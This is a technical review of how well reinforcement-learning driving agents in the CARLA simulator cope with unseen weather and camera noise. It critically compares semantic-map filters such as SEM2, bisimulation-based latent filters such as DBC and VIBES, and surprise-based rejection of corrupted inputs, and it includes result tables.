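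The test may be more informative than this calculation suggests. The same three trained copies of DreamerV2 probably drove in all the conditions, and if every copy lost about 13 per cent in the rain, the loss would be consistent however much the copies differed. The results for each copy would show whether this happened, but the published table contains only averages.

The evidence for a difference in absolute score is stronger. In hard rain with noise, SEM2 without the sampler scored 646 points more than DreamerV2, or about 3.6 standard errors. SEM2 is therefore the better choice of the two for a noisy camera. But it also led by 361 points at clear noon, so driving better in general accounts for much of its lead in the rain.

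Return is also an awkward measure of robustness. The reward increases with speed up to 8 metres per second. An agent that sensibly slows down in a rainstorm therefore loses return, while one that speeds up, as DAVE-2 did under Poisson noise, can gain return. Collision and lane-departure rates would have shown whether DreamerV2 crashed more or just drove more slowly, but Gao and colleagues report those rates only for ordinary driving.

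The clean lidar may be the most serious problem. SEM2's map closely resembles one in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Tomizuka, 2020). That system's lidar image showed surrounding objects from above, with the planned route drawn on top. If SEM2's lidar image has the same content, the clean lidar input contained most of what the map shows. Training the filter to draw the map could then have taught the policy to rely on lidar rather than to ignore irrelevant parts of the camera image.

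That would still be useful when mud covers the camera. But real rain and fog affect lidar too, and the result might not hold for a car with only cameras. Adding noise to the lidar, or removing it, would distinguish the two explanations.

Every bad-weather test combined new weather with noise, so it is unclear which of the two affected DreamerV2. The tests also used only one noise level, so they don't show how much noise it takes for SEM2 to start failing. Salt-and-pepper noise may be a fairly easy test, since DAVE-2 completed nearly all its simulated drives under it without any filter.

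Nor was there a DreamerV2 baseline trained on altered images, which might have been just as steady without a filter.

Gao and colleagues drew heatmaps of the latent states at clear noon and in the two bad-weather conditions. SEM2's filtered state changed visibly less than DreamerV2's state, as it should if the filter works. However, the heatmaps are illustrations rather than averages over many frames. The size of a change also matters less than its direction, because a small change along a direction that controls the steering can do more harm than a large one that does not affect the policy's output.

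### Rain that makes the brakes worse

SEM2's map contains no weather information, which matters if rain lengthens the braking distance. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the hard-rain test with weaker brakes. The table gives average returns at four levels of braking efficiency, all with the same camera noise.

| Agent | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 436.5 | 473.6 | 482.2 | 501.1 |
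| DreamerV2 | 1435.1 | 1444.9 | 1386.5 | 1384.5 |
| SEM2 without the sampler | 2081.1 | 2046.4 | 1858.2 | 1790.5 |
| Full SEM2 | 2757.6 | 2729.8 | 2681.4 | 2700.9 |

The filter gave no protection when the brakes were at 70 per cent. SEM2 without the sampler lost 14.0 per cent of its return, compared with 3.5 per cent for DreamerV2. Gao and colleagues accept that the filter alone doesn't make the agent robust to changes in how the car responds. They attribute the loss to poor control of the following distance, which the sampler seems to have corrected by replaying more near-collisions.

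By the same rough calculation as before, SEM2's loss here is about 2.2 standard errors, so the evidence for it is stronger than for the loss in rain and noise that the filter is supposed to have prevented. SEM2 still had the higher return at every braking level, so the filter didn't make it the worse policy overall.

The test can't show whether filtering out the rain caused the problem. All the agents had trained with normal brakes in dry weather, so none could have learned that rain requires earlier braking. A better test would make rain reliably weaken the brakes during training. An agent that could see the rain might then learn to keep its distance, while an agent with a perfect weather filter would have to discover the weak brakes by using them.

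SAC's return rose by about 15 per cent as its brakes got weaker. SAC drove poorly and often made little progress, so weaker brakes may have kept it moving. This is another reason not to treat a steady or rising return as proof of safe driving.

### Earlier policies that drive from a map

Engineers had tried replacing the image with a map before SEM2. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) trained one network to label each pixel of the camera image as road or not road. A second network, the driving policy, received only these labels and a command such as "turn left", and planned two points for the car to steer through.

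The policy was trained in CARLA's Town 1 in clear daytime, then tested in cloudy weather after rain. Policies that drove directly from camera images completed none of their 25 routes in the new weather, even with augmented training images. Training an image policy in 12 other weather conditions helped somewhat, but the road-map policy did better in both towns. These baselines are stronger than SEM2's.

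Müller and colleagues also drove a one-fifth-scale truck on real roads without training the policy further. In 11 short trials, the best image policy succeeded three times. The road-map policy succeeded nine times, or all 11 times with augmented training data. On three longer routes with 23 turns in total, it missed four turns at the first attempt, and the truck needed rescuing once after getting stuck on a kerb.

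Some of the road map's advantage may come from broader training data, as with the pretrained features that Mallak and Maalouf tested. The labelling network was trained on Cityscapes, a set of more than 20,000 annotated photographs from dozens of cities, while the image policies were trained only on simulator images. The output format also mattered, since a policy that turned the same road map directly into steering and throttle did poorly overall.

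In the team's tests, a labelling network trained in the simulator had an overlap score of 97.5 out of 100 on simulated roads but only 56.7 on real photographs. The network trained on Cityscapes scored 92.2 on the simulated roads and 87.4 on the photographs. A map predictor can therefore fail badly when the images change. This matters for SEM2 because its filter learned entirely from simulated images of one town in one kind of weather.

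The driving policy can learn to tolerate some of these errors. Müller and colleagues trained theirs on the labelling network's output, including its mistakes, rather than on perfect maps from the simulator. SEM2's policy was also trained on a state that its own network inferred. But both policies were exposed only to the errors that occurred under their training conditions, and heavy noise or fog may cause different ones.

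#### Adding a map without removing the image

In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) gave driving agents in *Grand Theft Auto V* maps as well as the camera image. The maps showed object and road-surface labels, distance, motion and surface colour. With correct maps from the game, the agents' success rate on streets in new areas was roughly double that of agents given only the image. Agents also did significantly better than image-only ones when a small network predicted the maps from the camera image.

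On familiar routes, agents with and without maps both succeeded almost every time, so the maps mainly helped in unfamiliar places. An agent with the same network structure but no map labels needed about ten times as much training data to match the one that predicted its maps, so extra network capacity is unlikely to explain the gain. SEM2 lacked a control of this kind.

These agents still received the full camera image, so the benefit must have come from making relevant details easier to use rather than from hiding irrelevant ones. The same may be true of SEM2. Learning to produce the map could have given its policy clearer information about lanes and vehicles, whether or not the filter discarded anything. Zhou and colleagues varied the weather and time of day in training, so their results don't show how such agents cope with new weather.

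#### Drawing the map without filtering

Chen, Li and Tomizuka used their map mainly to show people how the agent represented the scene. The map was generated from the same latent state that the policy used as input, so there was no filter. Across 10,000 simulated frames, the average difference between the generated and correct maps was 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That average is a poor measure of safety. The map measured 64 × 64 pixels with three colour channels. If the map omits a car that covers 10 pixels, getting one channel completely wrong there, the average error rises by 10 / (64 × 64 × 3), or about 0.0008, which is only a fortieth of the usual error. A training loss that weights every map pixel equally has the same weakness, although distant cars don't shrink in a view from above as they do in a camera image.

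Chen and colleagues found such errors when they examined crashes. In one, the agent hit a car that was missing from its map. In another, it hit a car that stuck out into its lane, although the map showed that car entirely within its own lane. They suggest that the agent had seen almost no cars out of lane in training. A map predictor can therefore replace an unusual scene with a typical one. If it does so in fog or noise, the policy's input will look stable even though it is wrong.

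### What newer systems add

The closest successor to SEM2, *Dreaming Across Towns* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2026), tests agents in new towns rather than under noise. Khanzada and Kwon trained DreamerV3-type agents in CARLA's Towns 5 and 6 and tested them in Towns 3 and 4. The agents had one front camera and no lidar, and they drove at noon in clear weather, without traffic.

The training target was an embedding from OpenCLIP, a pretrained model that summarises an image as 512 numbers, rather than a map. A small network turned the agent's memory into a "semantic feature", from which the model was trained to predict the embeddings of the next five frames. A second loss penalised information in the feature about which training town the car was in. In some versions the policy took only the semantic feature as input, much as SEM2's policy takes only the filtered state. In others it took the full latent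 state, and the feature was used only during training.

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Additions to the plain agent | Policy reads | Town 3 | Town 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full state | 5.3 | 33.4 |
| Augmented training images | Full state | 29.5 | 80.0 |
| Semantic prediction and town loss | Full state | 36.6 | 85.6 |
| Extra networks, no extra losses | Full state | 10.5 | 54.7 |
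| Extra networks, no extra losses | Semantic feature | 0.1 | 38.8 |
| All extra losses | Full state | 8.2 | 56.9 |
| All extra losses | Semantic feature | 0.7 | 53.8 |

The best agent had no filter between its latent state and its policy. Khanzada and Kwon conclude that the semantic feature works well as a training aid but poorly as the policy's only input. Comparing the best agent with the filtered ones exaggerates the difference, however, because their losses also differed. The last two rows are a closer match, and there the filter cost 7.5 points in Town 3 and 3.1 in Town 4. (They still differ in how heavily training weighted the semantic prediction.)

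This filter was also at a disadvantage to SEM2's because it read only the memory h, which in a standard recurrent state-space model doesn't yet include the newest image. SEM2's filter reads z as well. The result is therefore evidence against only this way of building a semantic filter.

Even the differences between unfiltered agents are hard to interpret. The extra networks in the fourth row had no training loss and no connection to the policy, so they shouldn't have affected the driving. Yet success in Town 4 was 21 points higher than for the plain agent. One reason may be that each town had only six test routes and agents tended to complete a given route almost always or almost never, so learning to complete one more route adds about 17 points.

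The gain from augmented images is much larger and harder to dismiss. This simple change raised success in Town 4 from 33.4 to 80.0 per cent, most of the way to the best result, so the missing baseline could matter a lot for SEM2.

Khanzada and Kwon also found that training a model to remove information can make its driving worse. When they kept the town loss on the semantic feature but dropped the semantic prediction, the agent completed no routes and drove at about 1 kilometre per hour. The loss seems to have damaged information needed for driving, even though the policy still read the full state. SEM2 has no comparable loss, which may make it safer to train but less able to filter out irrelevant details.

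Other recent agents with world models get their maps from the simulator. *InDRiVE* (2025), an earlier system from Khanzada and Kwon, drives from CARLA's labelled image of the scene. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses a rendered bird's-eye view that includes the intentions of other vehicles, and *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also builds its bird's-eye view from privileged information. Camera noise can't alter any of these inputs, so good results with them don't show that a policy can cope with a poor image.

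### What the labels leave out

SEM2's map omits the state of the traffic lights, and its reward has no term for running a red light. Gao and colleagues report that the agent learned to wait at junctions with the other cars. It might be following the traffic rather than the signal, in which case it could run a red light on an empty road.

Debris is a harder case because engineers can't list every object that might fall off a lorry. Suppose the scene contains labelled content r and an unlabelled object c, such as a mattress in the lane. The correct map m is the same with or without the mattress:

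m(r, c) = m(r, no object)

A filter that keeps only what the map shows will also give the same output in both cases:

sᵐ(r, c) = sᵐ(r, no object)

The policy has no other input, so it chooses the same action and drives into the mattress. This failure becomes more certain as the filter matches its labels more closely.

An imperfect filter may let through some information about the mattress, and SEM2's filtered state is large enough to hold it. But there is no reason to expect a policy trained without debris to respond correctly to that information. The reward could train the filter to keep information about debris, since a collision subtracts 200 points, but only if the agent hits debris during training.

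Even a perfect map does not guarantee robust driving. PlanT 2.0 receives exact object positions, but it was the worst of the four strongest planners in *Fail2Drive* at steering around unfamiliar obstacles.

Robot experiments show that an omission can be easy to overlook. Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Make the Pertinent Salient*, trained DreamerV3 agents to reconstruct only the parts of the image that a person had marked as relevant. With correct masks, agents working in front of distracting videos did about as well on most tasks as agents trained without distractions. The running cheetah was an exception. Its mask included the animal's body but not the ground, which the team thinks the agent may have needed to judge contact with its feet.

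Labels can also be wrong in individual frames. Kim and colleagues used masks from a segmentation model that had learned from a single example. The masks sometimes missed parts of the robot, and the world model learned to miss them too. They then trained a second mask predictor and ignored the reconstruction error at pixels that this predictor marked as relevant but the segmentation model didn't. This raised the cheetah's return from 486 to 619. The method can correct occasional omissions, but not a category that is missing from every mask.

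They also found that, with the same imperfect masks, agents that saw the whole image and used the masks only as a training target did better on five of six tasks than agents that saw only the masked image. SEM2 falls between these designs because its encoder receives the full camera image, but its policy reads only a state trained to draw the map.

If the policy receives the image as well as the map, as in Zhou and colleagues' work, it can see debris, but it can also see the clouds again. Adding classes to the map covers only the hazards that someone has thought of. A label for free space, which marks where the road is physically clear, would cover solid objects of any kind, but it would miss hazards that don't block the road, such as a red light or ice.

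## Do filters trained on rewards and dynamics make driving more robust?

There is little evidence that filters trained on rewards and dynamics make driving more robust. In the best-known test, on a simulated highway, an agent with such a filter drove 45 per cent further than a similar agent without one. A later study repeated the test with a modified network and longer training and found no advantage. Neither of these studies, nor two others that used the same highway, describes a test in weather that the agents had not encountered in training. The better evidence for these filters comes from simulated robots shown against unfamiliar background videos, where agents with some newer filters score far above agents without them.

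Filters trained on rewards and dynamics need no map, so nobody has to list in advance what matters for driving. However, the reward often arrives late.

### When two situations count as the same

Bisimulation can account for delayed rewards. Two states are bisimilar if each action gives the same reward in both and the same probability of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Because this definition is recursive, it also distinguishes states that differ only in later rewards, such as an empty road and a road with a stopped car far ahead.

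Taken literally, the definition is too strict to use, since the smallest difference in reward would put two states in different groups. A bisimulation metric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a distance:

d(i, j) = maxₐ [(1 − c)·|R(i, a) − R(j, a)| + c·W(P(i, a), P(j, a))]

R is the reward for action a, P is the probability distribution over next states, and c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability between states. The metric d itself is the distance used for each move.

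In an invented example with c = 0.99, a car has only one possible action. In state A it drives along an empty road and earns a reward of 1 at every step. In state B it is stuck and earns 0 at every step. Neither state ever changes, so:

d(A, B) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × d(A, B), which gives d(A, B) = 1

A sunny picture and a cloudy picture of the empty road are at distance 0, however many pixels differ. If the car in state C still earns 1 per step but will get stuck in 50 steps, then C is at distance 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, from A, even though both states bring the same reward for now. An encoder that reproduced these distances would keep information about the obstacle and discard the appearance of the sky.

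### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the metric into a training objective called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state z of 50 numbers. Training then takes pairs of past situations and reduces:

J = (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ·W₂(P̂ᵢ, P̂ⱼ))²

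The first term is the distance between the two latent states, added up over all 50 numbers. The remaining terms give the target for that distance, which is the difference in reward r plus γ = 0.99 times the distance between the predicted next latent states, P̂ᵢ and P̂ⱼ. W₂ is a version of the Wasserstein distance that has a simple formula for the bell-shaped predictions DBC uses. The loss uses only the actions the agent took, because searching for the action that separates two states most would be too slow with images. DBC has no image decoder, so training does not reward the encoder for storing details such as clouds.

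Nothing removes them quickly either. Suppose the sunny and cloudy pictures of the empty road differ by 1 in a single latent number, and the sky stays the same from one step to the next. The target distance is 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so the loss is (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001. Repeated updates should eventually shrink the gap to zero, but each has only a weak effect, which small prediction errors could outweigh.

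Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on what the filter can cost. If the encoder groups states that lie within a distance ε of each other, and L is its largest error in any distance, then:

|V\*(s) − V\*(φ(s))| ≤ (2ε + 2L) / ((1 − γ)(1 − c))

V\* is the highest achievable return with later rewards discounted, starting from the true state s in the first term and from its group φ(s) in the second. The bound falls to zero as the encoder becomes exact, but it is very loose for realistic settings. The theorem behind it requires c to be at least γ. If both are 0.99, the right-hand side is 20,000 × (ε + L). With rewards between 0 and 1, no discounted return can exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε + L reaches 0.005.

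The bound gives even less support for robustness, because L is the largest error over all states, including those in fog, while training can reduce the error only on images the agent has seen. If fog doesn't change the task, the true bisimulation distance between a clear state and the same state in fog is zero, but the encoder has to estimate that distance from foggy pixels. The bound assumes that it can, which is the fourth premise in the argument for filtering.

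The theory also assumes that each observation, here a short stack of frames, identifies the true state. Dense fog or a lorry that hides a cyclist breaks that assumption, and DBC has no memory that could supply the missing information.

### The highway test

Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on a figure-of-eight highway in CARLA's Town 4, among 20 other vehicles. Five roof cameras gave the agent a 300-degree view, reduced to 84 × 420 pixels. Each drive lasted up to 50 seconds. The reward was progress along the highway in metres, minus penalties for steering and collision force.

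The table compares DBC with plain SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP is an earlier agent that also learns its latent state by predicting rewards and the next latent state, but it doesn't fit bisimulation distances directly. The figures are averages over 100 drives after 100,000 training steps.

| | SAC | DeepMDP | DBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 123.2 | 106.7 | 179.0 |
| Successful drives | 12% | 17% | 24% |
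| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |

DBC drove farther than SAC by about four standard errors. But those errors come from the 100 test drives, so they don't capture variation between training runs, of which there were only three.

DeepMDP's crash intensity was 27 per cent lower than DBC's, but it also drove a much shorter distance. If crash intensity is the total for a drive, it comes to about 15 per metre for DBC, 18 for DeepMDP and 37 for SAC. In that case, both filtered agents had at most about half of SAC's crash intensity per metre, and fitting the bisimulation metric mainly increased the distance driven.

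Zhang and colleagues say that DBC learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. Their evidence is a plot of the latent space, in which scenes with the same traffic situation lay close together despite different skies and wall colours. But they don't mention keeping any weather out of training, so the agent had probably trained in all these conditions. The highway result is evidence that DBC learns faster amid distractions, but it doesn't show how the agent would drive in weather it had never seen.

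In tests on simulated robots, agents trained with drifting coloured circles as a background distraction still performed well when natural video replaced the circles.

### The advantage disappears

*Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (Bertran, Talbott and colleagues, 2022) repeated the highway test with the same cameras, traffic and reward. SAC had an average return of 168 over five training runs, compared with 160 for DBC and between 148 and 158 for three other bisimulation methods. Since penalties only lower the return, SAC must have covered at least 168 metres on average, up from 123 metres in the original test.

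Bertran and colleagues had made what they call minor adjustments to the network. The policy and the value estimator shared one encoder, which processed each frame separately. The team concludes that the original network was poorly suited to the task and that bisimulation had compensated for this.

That is plausible, but the network was not the only change. The repetition's listed settings also include a learning rate 100 times as high, batches four times as large, and 500,000 training steps instead of 100,000. SAC may have caught up with bisimulation during the longer training. Bisimulation could still speed up early learning on this highway, but the repetition gives no sign of a lasting benefit.

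They also found a fault in DBC's loss, which compares two states using independently drawn actions. Suppose a policy accelerates half the time, for a reward of 1, and brakes half the time, for a reward of 0. If DBC compares a state with itself, the two actions differ in half of all draws, so the average difference in reward is 0.5 and the state appears to be some distance from itself. "Entangled" bisimulation uses the same random draw for both actions, so identical states get identical actions and the distance is zero.

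The team tested the correction by training agents on six simulated robot tasks with a moving camera and video backgrounds. They used two videos in training and 30 others in testing. The base agent, DrQ, is SAC with randomly shifted training images. The table shows average returns over five runs.

| Task | DrQ | DrQ with DBC's loss | DrQ with the corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 311 | 132 | 735 |
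| Cartpole | 229 | 207 | 270 |
| Cheetah | 145 | 134 | 146 |
| Finger | 293 | 144 | 487 |
| Reacher | 613 | 410 | 574 |
| Walker | 142 | 150 | 472 |

DBC's original loss lowered the return on five of the six tasks. The corrected version raised it substantially on three tasks and changed it much less on the others. Reacher's return fell slightly, and with a smaller network the cheetah's fell from 156 to 124, so Bertran and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they say that bisimulation harmed none of the tasks. They also tuned the strength of the bisimulation loss for each method and reported only the best setting.

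These gains are evidence that the corrected filter helps, since the videos were unfamiliar. Yet the same correction made no difference on the highway, where the agent using it scored 157. Bertran and colleagues do not explain why it helps so much on some tasks and not at all on others.

### Two more filters on the same road

Liang, Chen and Liu (2023), in *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, left DBC out of their highway comparison because DBC's public code didn't reproduce the standard performance. Their method, SAR, uses actions instead of rewards to determine what is relevant. A small network is trained to predict a mathematical summary of the agent's next several actions from the latent state, with the rewards as an extra input. The idea is that the relevant parts of an image are those that move as the agent acts.

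SAR was tested in changing wind, rain, cloud and sunlight, and each method was trained three times. CURL trains its encoder to match different views of the same image, while CRESP trains its own encoder to predict sequences of rewards. The table gives each method's best scores.

| | CURL | DrQ | CRESP | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 172.5 | 158.1 | 115.7 | 219.4 |
| Successful drives | 14% | 21% | 8% | 30% |
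| Crash intensity | 4,311 | 3,313 | 3,898 | 4,023 |

SAR drove 27 per cent further than CURL, the next best method. CRESP, the only method here that filters by reward alone, drove the shortest distance, but its results varied so much between runs (a spread of 50 metres) that its rank is uncertain. SAR crashed harder than DrQ, which Liang and colleagues attribute to SAR's longer drives. SAR's crash intensity per metre was slightly lower than DrQ's, which supports their explanation.

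The comparison lacks a plain SAC agent with a well-chosen network, the baseline that eliminated DBC's advantage. Liang and colleagues also do not describe reserving any weather conditions for testing on the highway.

SAR's central assumption, that the background moves independently of the agent's actions, also fits driving badly. When a car turns, the buildings and clouds in its camera images shift with the steering, so an encoder could help predict the actions by tracking the skyline. The event-camera network in *VISTA 2.0* failed in a similar way.

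Kim, Ha and Kim (2025), in *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning*, combine learned dynamics with heavily altered training images. They make two versions of each image, one slightly shifted and one with changes such as random colours or textures. Training then has three parts:

- A discriminator tries to tell which version a latent state came from, and the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable.
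- An inverse model works out which action led from a latent state of one version to the next latent state of the other.
- A forward model uses that inferred action to predict the next latent state.

On the highway, the weather changed both between and during drives. Self-Predictive Dynamics (SPD) learned fastest and had the highest return over three training runs. SODA, which also uses strongly altered images but has no dynamics model, came close. All the methods SPD was compared with date from 2021 or earlier.

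Kim, Ha and Kim then measured what they believed was the cause. They collected 50 images at each of three places in CARLA, with different sun, rain, shadows and passing cars, and computed the distances between latent states for the same place. The distances for CURL were 1.6 to 3.9 times those for SPD, and the distances for SODA were 1.3 to 2.4 times those for SPD.

This fits the idea that SPD ignores the weather, but distance alone is an incomplete measure. An encoder that gave every image almost the same latent state would score best, but no policy could drive with it. Halving every number in a latent state would also halve the distances without removing any information. A better measure would divide the distance between latent states for two weathers at one place by the distance between latent states for two traffic situations. SODA's result is another reason for caution, since it drove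 nearly as well as SPD with latent states up to 2.4 times as far apart.

### Learning amid distractions and coping with new ones

In all four highway studies, the agents seem to have trained and been tested under the same range of conditions, so the results may reflect faster learning rather than robustness. The robot experiments by Kim, Ha and Kim show that the two can differ widely.

They trained agents to make a simulated robot walk in front of either coloured circles or natural video. They also tested agents on the video after training them only with circles. The table gives average returns over three runs. PAD is an agent that updates its encoder during the test.

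| Agent | Circles in training and test | Circles in training, video in test | Video in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 494 | 271 | 104 |
| CURL | 917 | 408 | 812 |
| SODA | 869 | 754 | 404 |
| PAD | 862 | 835 | 73 |
| SPD | 895 | 855 | 896 |

CURL learned to walk slightly better than SPD with circles in the background. When video replaced the circles, CURL lost 56 per cent of its return and SPD lost 5 per cent. A comparison with circles alone would have wrongly ranked CURL as more robust than SPD.

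PAD, by contrast, learned almost nothing when the video was there from the start, but walked well in front of the same kind of video after learning without it. The video interfered with learning much more than with walking for PAD and, to a lesser extent, for SODA and DrQ.

The drop in SPD's own performance ranged from under 2 per cent on the cheetah task to 33 per cent on the target-reaching task. Training on altered images probably explains part of its robustness, since an encoder trained on random colours and textures is better prepared for a new background. But in an ablation, agents with only the altered images and the discriminator did worst, and adding the inverse model improved them greatly, so learning the dynamics seems to have helped too.

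In their robot tests, Liang and colleagues directly measured how far each agent's score fell from familiar to unfamiliar videos, as a share of its familiar score. This is the same calculation as sensitivity. Most agents lost between 10 and 30 per cent, and SAR lost the least on most tasks. The same measurement on the highway, with some weather kept out of training, would have shown whether the filters make driving more robust.

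### The Hybrid RSSM adds masking

A bisimulation loss can leave irrelevant detail in the latent state, as suggested by how weakly it pulls the sunny and cloudy pictures together. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* proposes the Hybrid RSSM, which hides parts of the image to remove more of this detail. The model builds on DreamerV3 but has no image decoder.

Training starts with a sequence of frames, cut into blocks of 10 × 10 pixels that last four frames. It blanks out half of the blocks at random. One branch of the network processes the masked frames, and a slowly updated copy processes the full ones. Both use the memory of the masked branch, which keeps the two from drifting apart. Two losses then shape the latent state, where s comes from the full frames and sᵐ from the masked ones:

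L_rec = mean squared difference between s and sᵐ, after scaling

L_sim = (d(sᵢ, sᵐⱼ) − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ·d(ŝᵢ₊₁, ŝᵐⱼ₊₁))²

L_rec is a latent reconstruction loss that trains the network to recover the full latent state from half the image, which favours information that many parts of the image share. L_sim is a bisimulation loss much like DBC's, where d is the cosine distance and ŝ is the world model's prediction. The remaining losses are DreamerV3's, except for image reconstruction.

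The paper argues that both losses are necessary. Random masking doesn't distinguish a cloud from a pedestrian, so another loss has to tie the latent state to the reward. Bisimulation does that, but with an imperfect world model it may not remove all the noise. The paper's numerical example of this doesn't work as printed, because it uses cosine similarity where the loss uses cosine distance. With cosine distance, the error is about 0.06, well above the example's tolerance of 0.01. The general point still holds, because a loss close to zero doesn't guarantee that the noise has gone.

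Masking risks hiding small objects. The Hybrid RSSM did slightly worse than two other agents at balancing a pole on a cart, perhaps because the masks hid the thin pole. A distant traffic light would be just as easy to hide.

None of the 14 task settings in the experiments involved driving. The Hybrid RSSM beat most other agents on tasks with greyscale video backgrounds, and removing either the masking or the bisimulation loss made it worse. It also controlled a robot arm in front of photographs of real homes. Its return was 278 on turning a tap, compared with 138 for DreamerV3 and 92 for the next best filter. Its return on lifting a cube was 284, barely above TIA's 274.

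### Variational bisimulation and a wider comparison

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, compare a new filter, VIBES, with ten other methods. VIBES keeps most of Dreamer but replaces image reconstruction. Training maximises the sum over time of:

log p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) − log p_adv(sₜ | all earlier images, states and actions) + log p(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ)

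The first term measures how well the world model predicts the next latent state from the current one. The subtracted term measures how well an "adversary" network predicts that same state from the whole history. If the adversary does better, the latent state has lost information that helps predict the future, and the objective penalises the gap. The last term requires the latent state to predict the reward. Because the theory treats histories as states, it doesn't assume, as DBC does, that a single image reveals everything, so it suits driving better.

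Freed and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the best solutions group histories in a way that satisfies bisimulation. But treating every history as different also satisfies it, so the objective alone doesn't force the filter to discard anything. The pressure to discard comes from a bottleneck, because each latent state's fixed length and slight random noise limit how much it can hold. The proof therefore covers only whether the filter keeps relevant information. The evidence that it discards the rest, which robustness depends on, is experimental.

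Those experiments used the same six robot tasks as Bertran and colleagues, with changing body colours, a moving camera and, in the test, unfamiliar background videos. The table gives the average return for some of the methods. The last two rows are for altered versions of VIBES.

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| DBC | 68 |
| SAR | 173 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| CURL | 391 |
| Hybrid RSSM | 599 |
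| VIBES | 701 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| VIBES with image reconstruction instead | 417 |

Replacing reconstruction with reward and latent prediction in VIBES raised the return from 417 to 606 with almost the same network, and the adversary added another 95 points. On the walking task, however, reconstruction scored higher, with 639 against 574. Some of VIBES's lead over DreamerV3 also comes from its network design, because the version of VIBES that reconstructs images scored 417 while DreamerV3, which also reconstructs them, scored 277.

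VIBES did especially well at reaching a target, with a return of 930 compared with 598 for the Hybrid RSSM. The target's position determines the reward, but it changes between episodes and the robot can't move the target. Freed and colleagues suggest that many filters fail to capture such features because they focus on what the agent controls. A traffic light is a similar feature if the reward penalises running a red light.

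DBC and SAR both did worse than unfiltered DreamerV3. On the four tasks that both studies used, SAR averaged 246 in this study and 665 in tests by its developers, Liang and colleagues. Those earlier tests changed only the background, so the moving camera and changing colours in this study may explain much of the difference. A car's cameras also move as it drives. Bertran and colleagues also found that removing camera movement raised the average return of one of their corrected filters from 420 to 511.

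A robust agent should earn high returns in front of new videos, but Freed and colleagues don't report the corresponding returns for the training videos. Their results therefore don't show how much each agent's returns fell on the new videos, and part of VIBES's lead may reflect better learning rather than greater robustness.

The evidence for filtering is weaker on the robot-arm tasks. Freed and colleagues reran DreamerV3 on the two tasks used to test the Hybrid RSSM. Its returns were 607 for lifting the cube and 851 for turning the tap, compared with 562 and 757 for VIBES, but neither difference was statistically significant. DreamerV3 had scored only 138 on the tap in the earlier paper, which used an unofficial version of the software. As on the highway, the filter's advantage disappeared against a stronger baseline, although VIBES had less than a third as many learned parameters as DreamerV3.

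DreamerV3 performed as well as VIBES even though it stored much more of the background. For each frame, the team found the five most similar latent states from other episodes and checked whether they came from the same room. During cube lifting, 41 per cent of these states came from the same room for DreamerV3 and 8 per cent for VIBES, compared with about 1 per cent by chance. A policy can evidently act well on a latent state with a lot of irrelevant detail, which weakens the second premise of the argument for filtering. However, the rooms came from a fixed pool of 88, so DreamerV3 may have learned to ignore only those rooms and might still fail in a new one.

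## How do latent filters compare with other remedies?

Some other remedies have better evidence than latent filters, but few studies have compared them with filters on equal terms. In the most direct comparison on a driving task, an agent that rejected corrupted images and relied on its own predictions beat one with the Hybrid RSSM filter. But the images in that test may have been maps drawn by the simulator, which would have given the filter little to remove. The strongest result on a real road comes from training on perturbed images. A small steering network trained this way completed all 12 drives in bad conditions, while the original network completed one.

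### Rejecting surprising input

A latent filter changes what the latent state contains. Rejection instead decides, frame by frame, whether an input should reach the latent state at all. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues base this decision on a quantity that a Dreamer-type agent can already compute:

surprise = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

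Here p is what the world model predicts from memory, and q is its estimate after the new image. In an invented example, the model predicts a 10 per cent chance of a car in the lane ahead. The surprise is about 0.07 nats if the image lowers that chance to 1 per cent, and 2.2 nats if the image raises it to 99 per cent.

The team found that surprise rose with the strength of the noise in every environment they tested. But a real car pulling into the lane can be as surprising as a patch of glare that the network mistakes for a car, so high surprise doesn't show that an image is wrong.

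For a car with several inputs, the team used surprise to choose which ones to use. The agent first computes the surprise for each input alone. It then blanks the inputs one after another, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the latent state with the lowest surprise. With seven inputs, this takes about 14 evaluations, compared with 127 for trying every combination. In CARLA, it usually did about as well as the full search. The agent trains with random inputs blanked so that it still works when some are missing.

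In the CARLA tests, up to five inputs failed at once. The agent with rejection scored highest overall, and its lead was clearest under glare and jitter (random shifts in brightness or contrast). In a stop-sign task with Gaussian noise, an agent trained on images with that noise did equally well. Delayed images were harder to handle, and scores fell almost steadily as the delay grew. One likely reason is that an old image still looks like an ordinary road.

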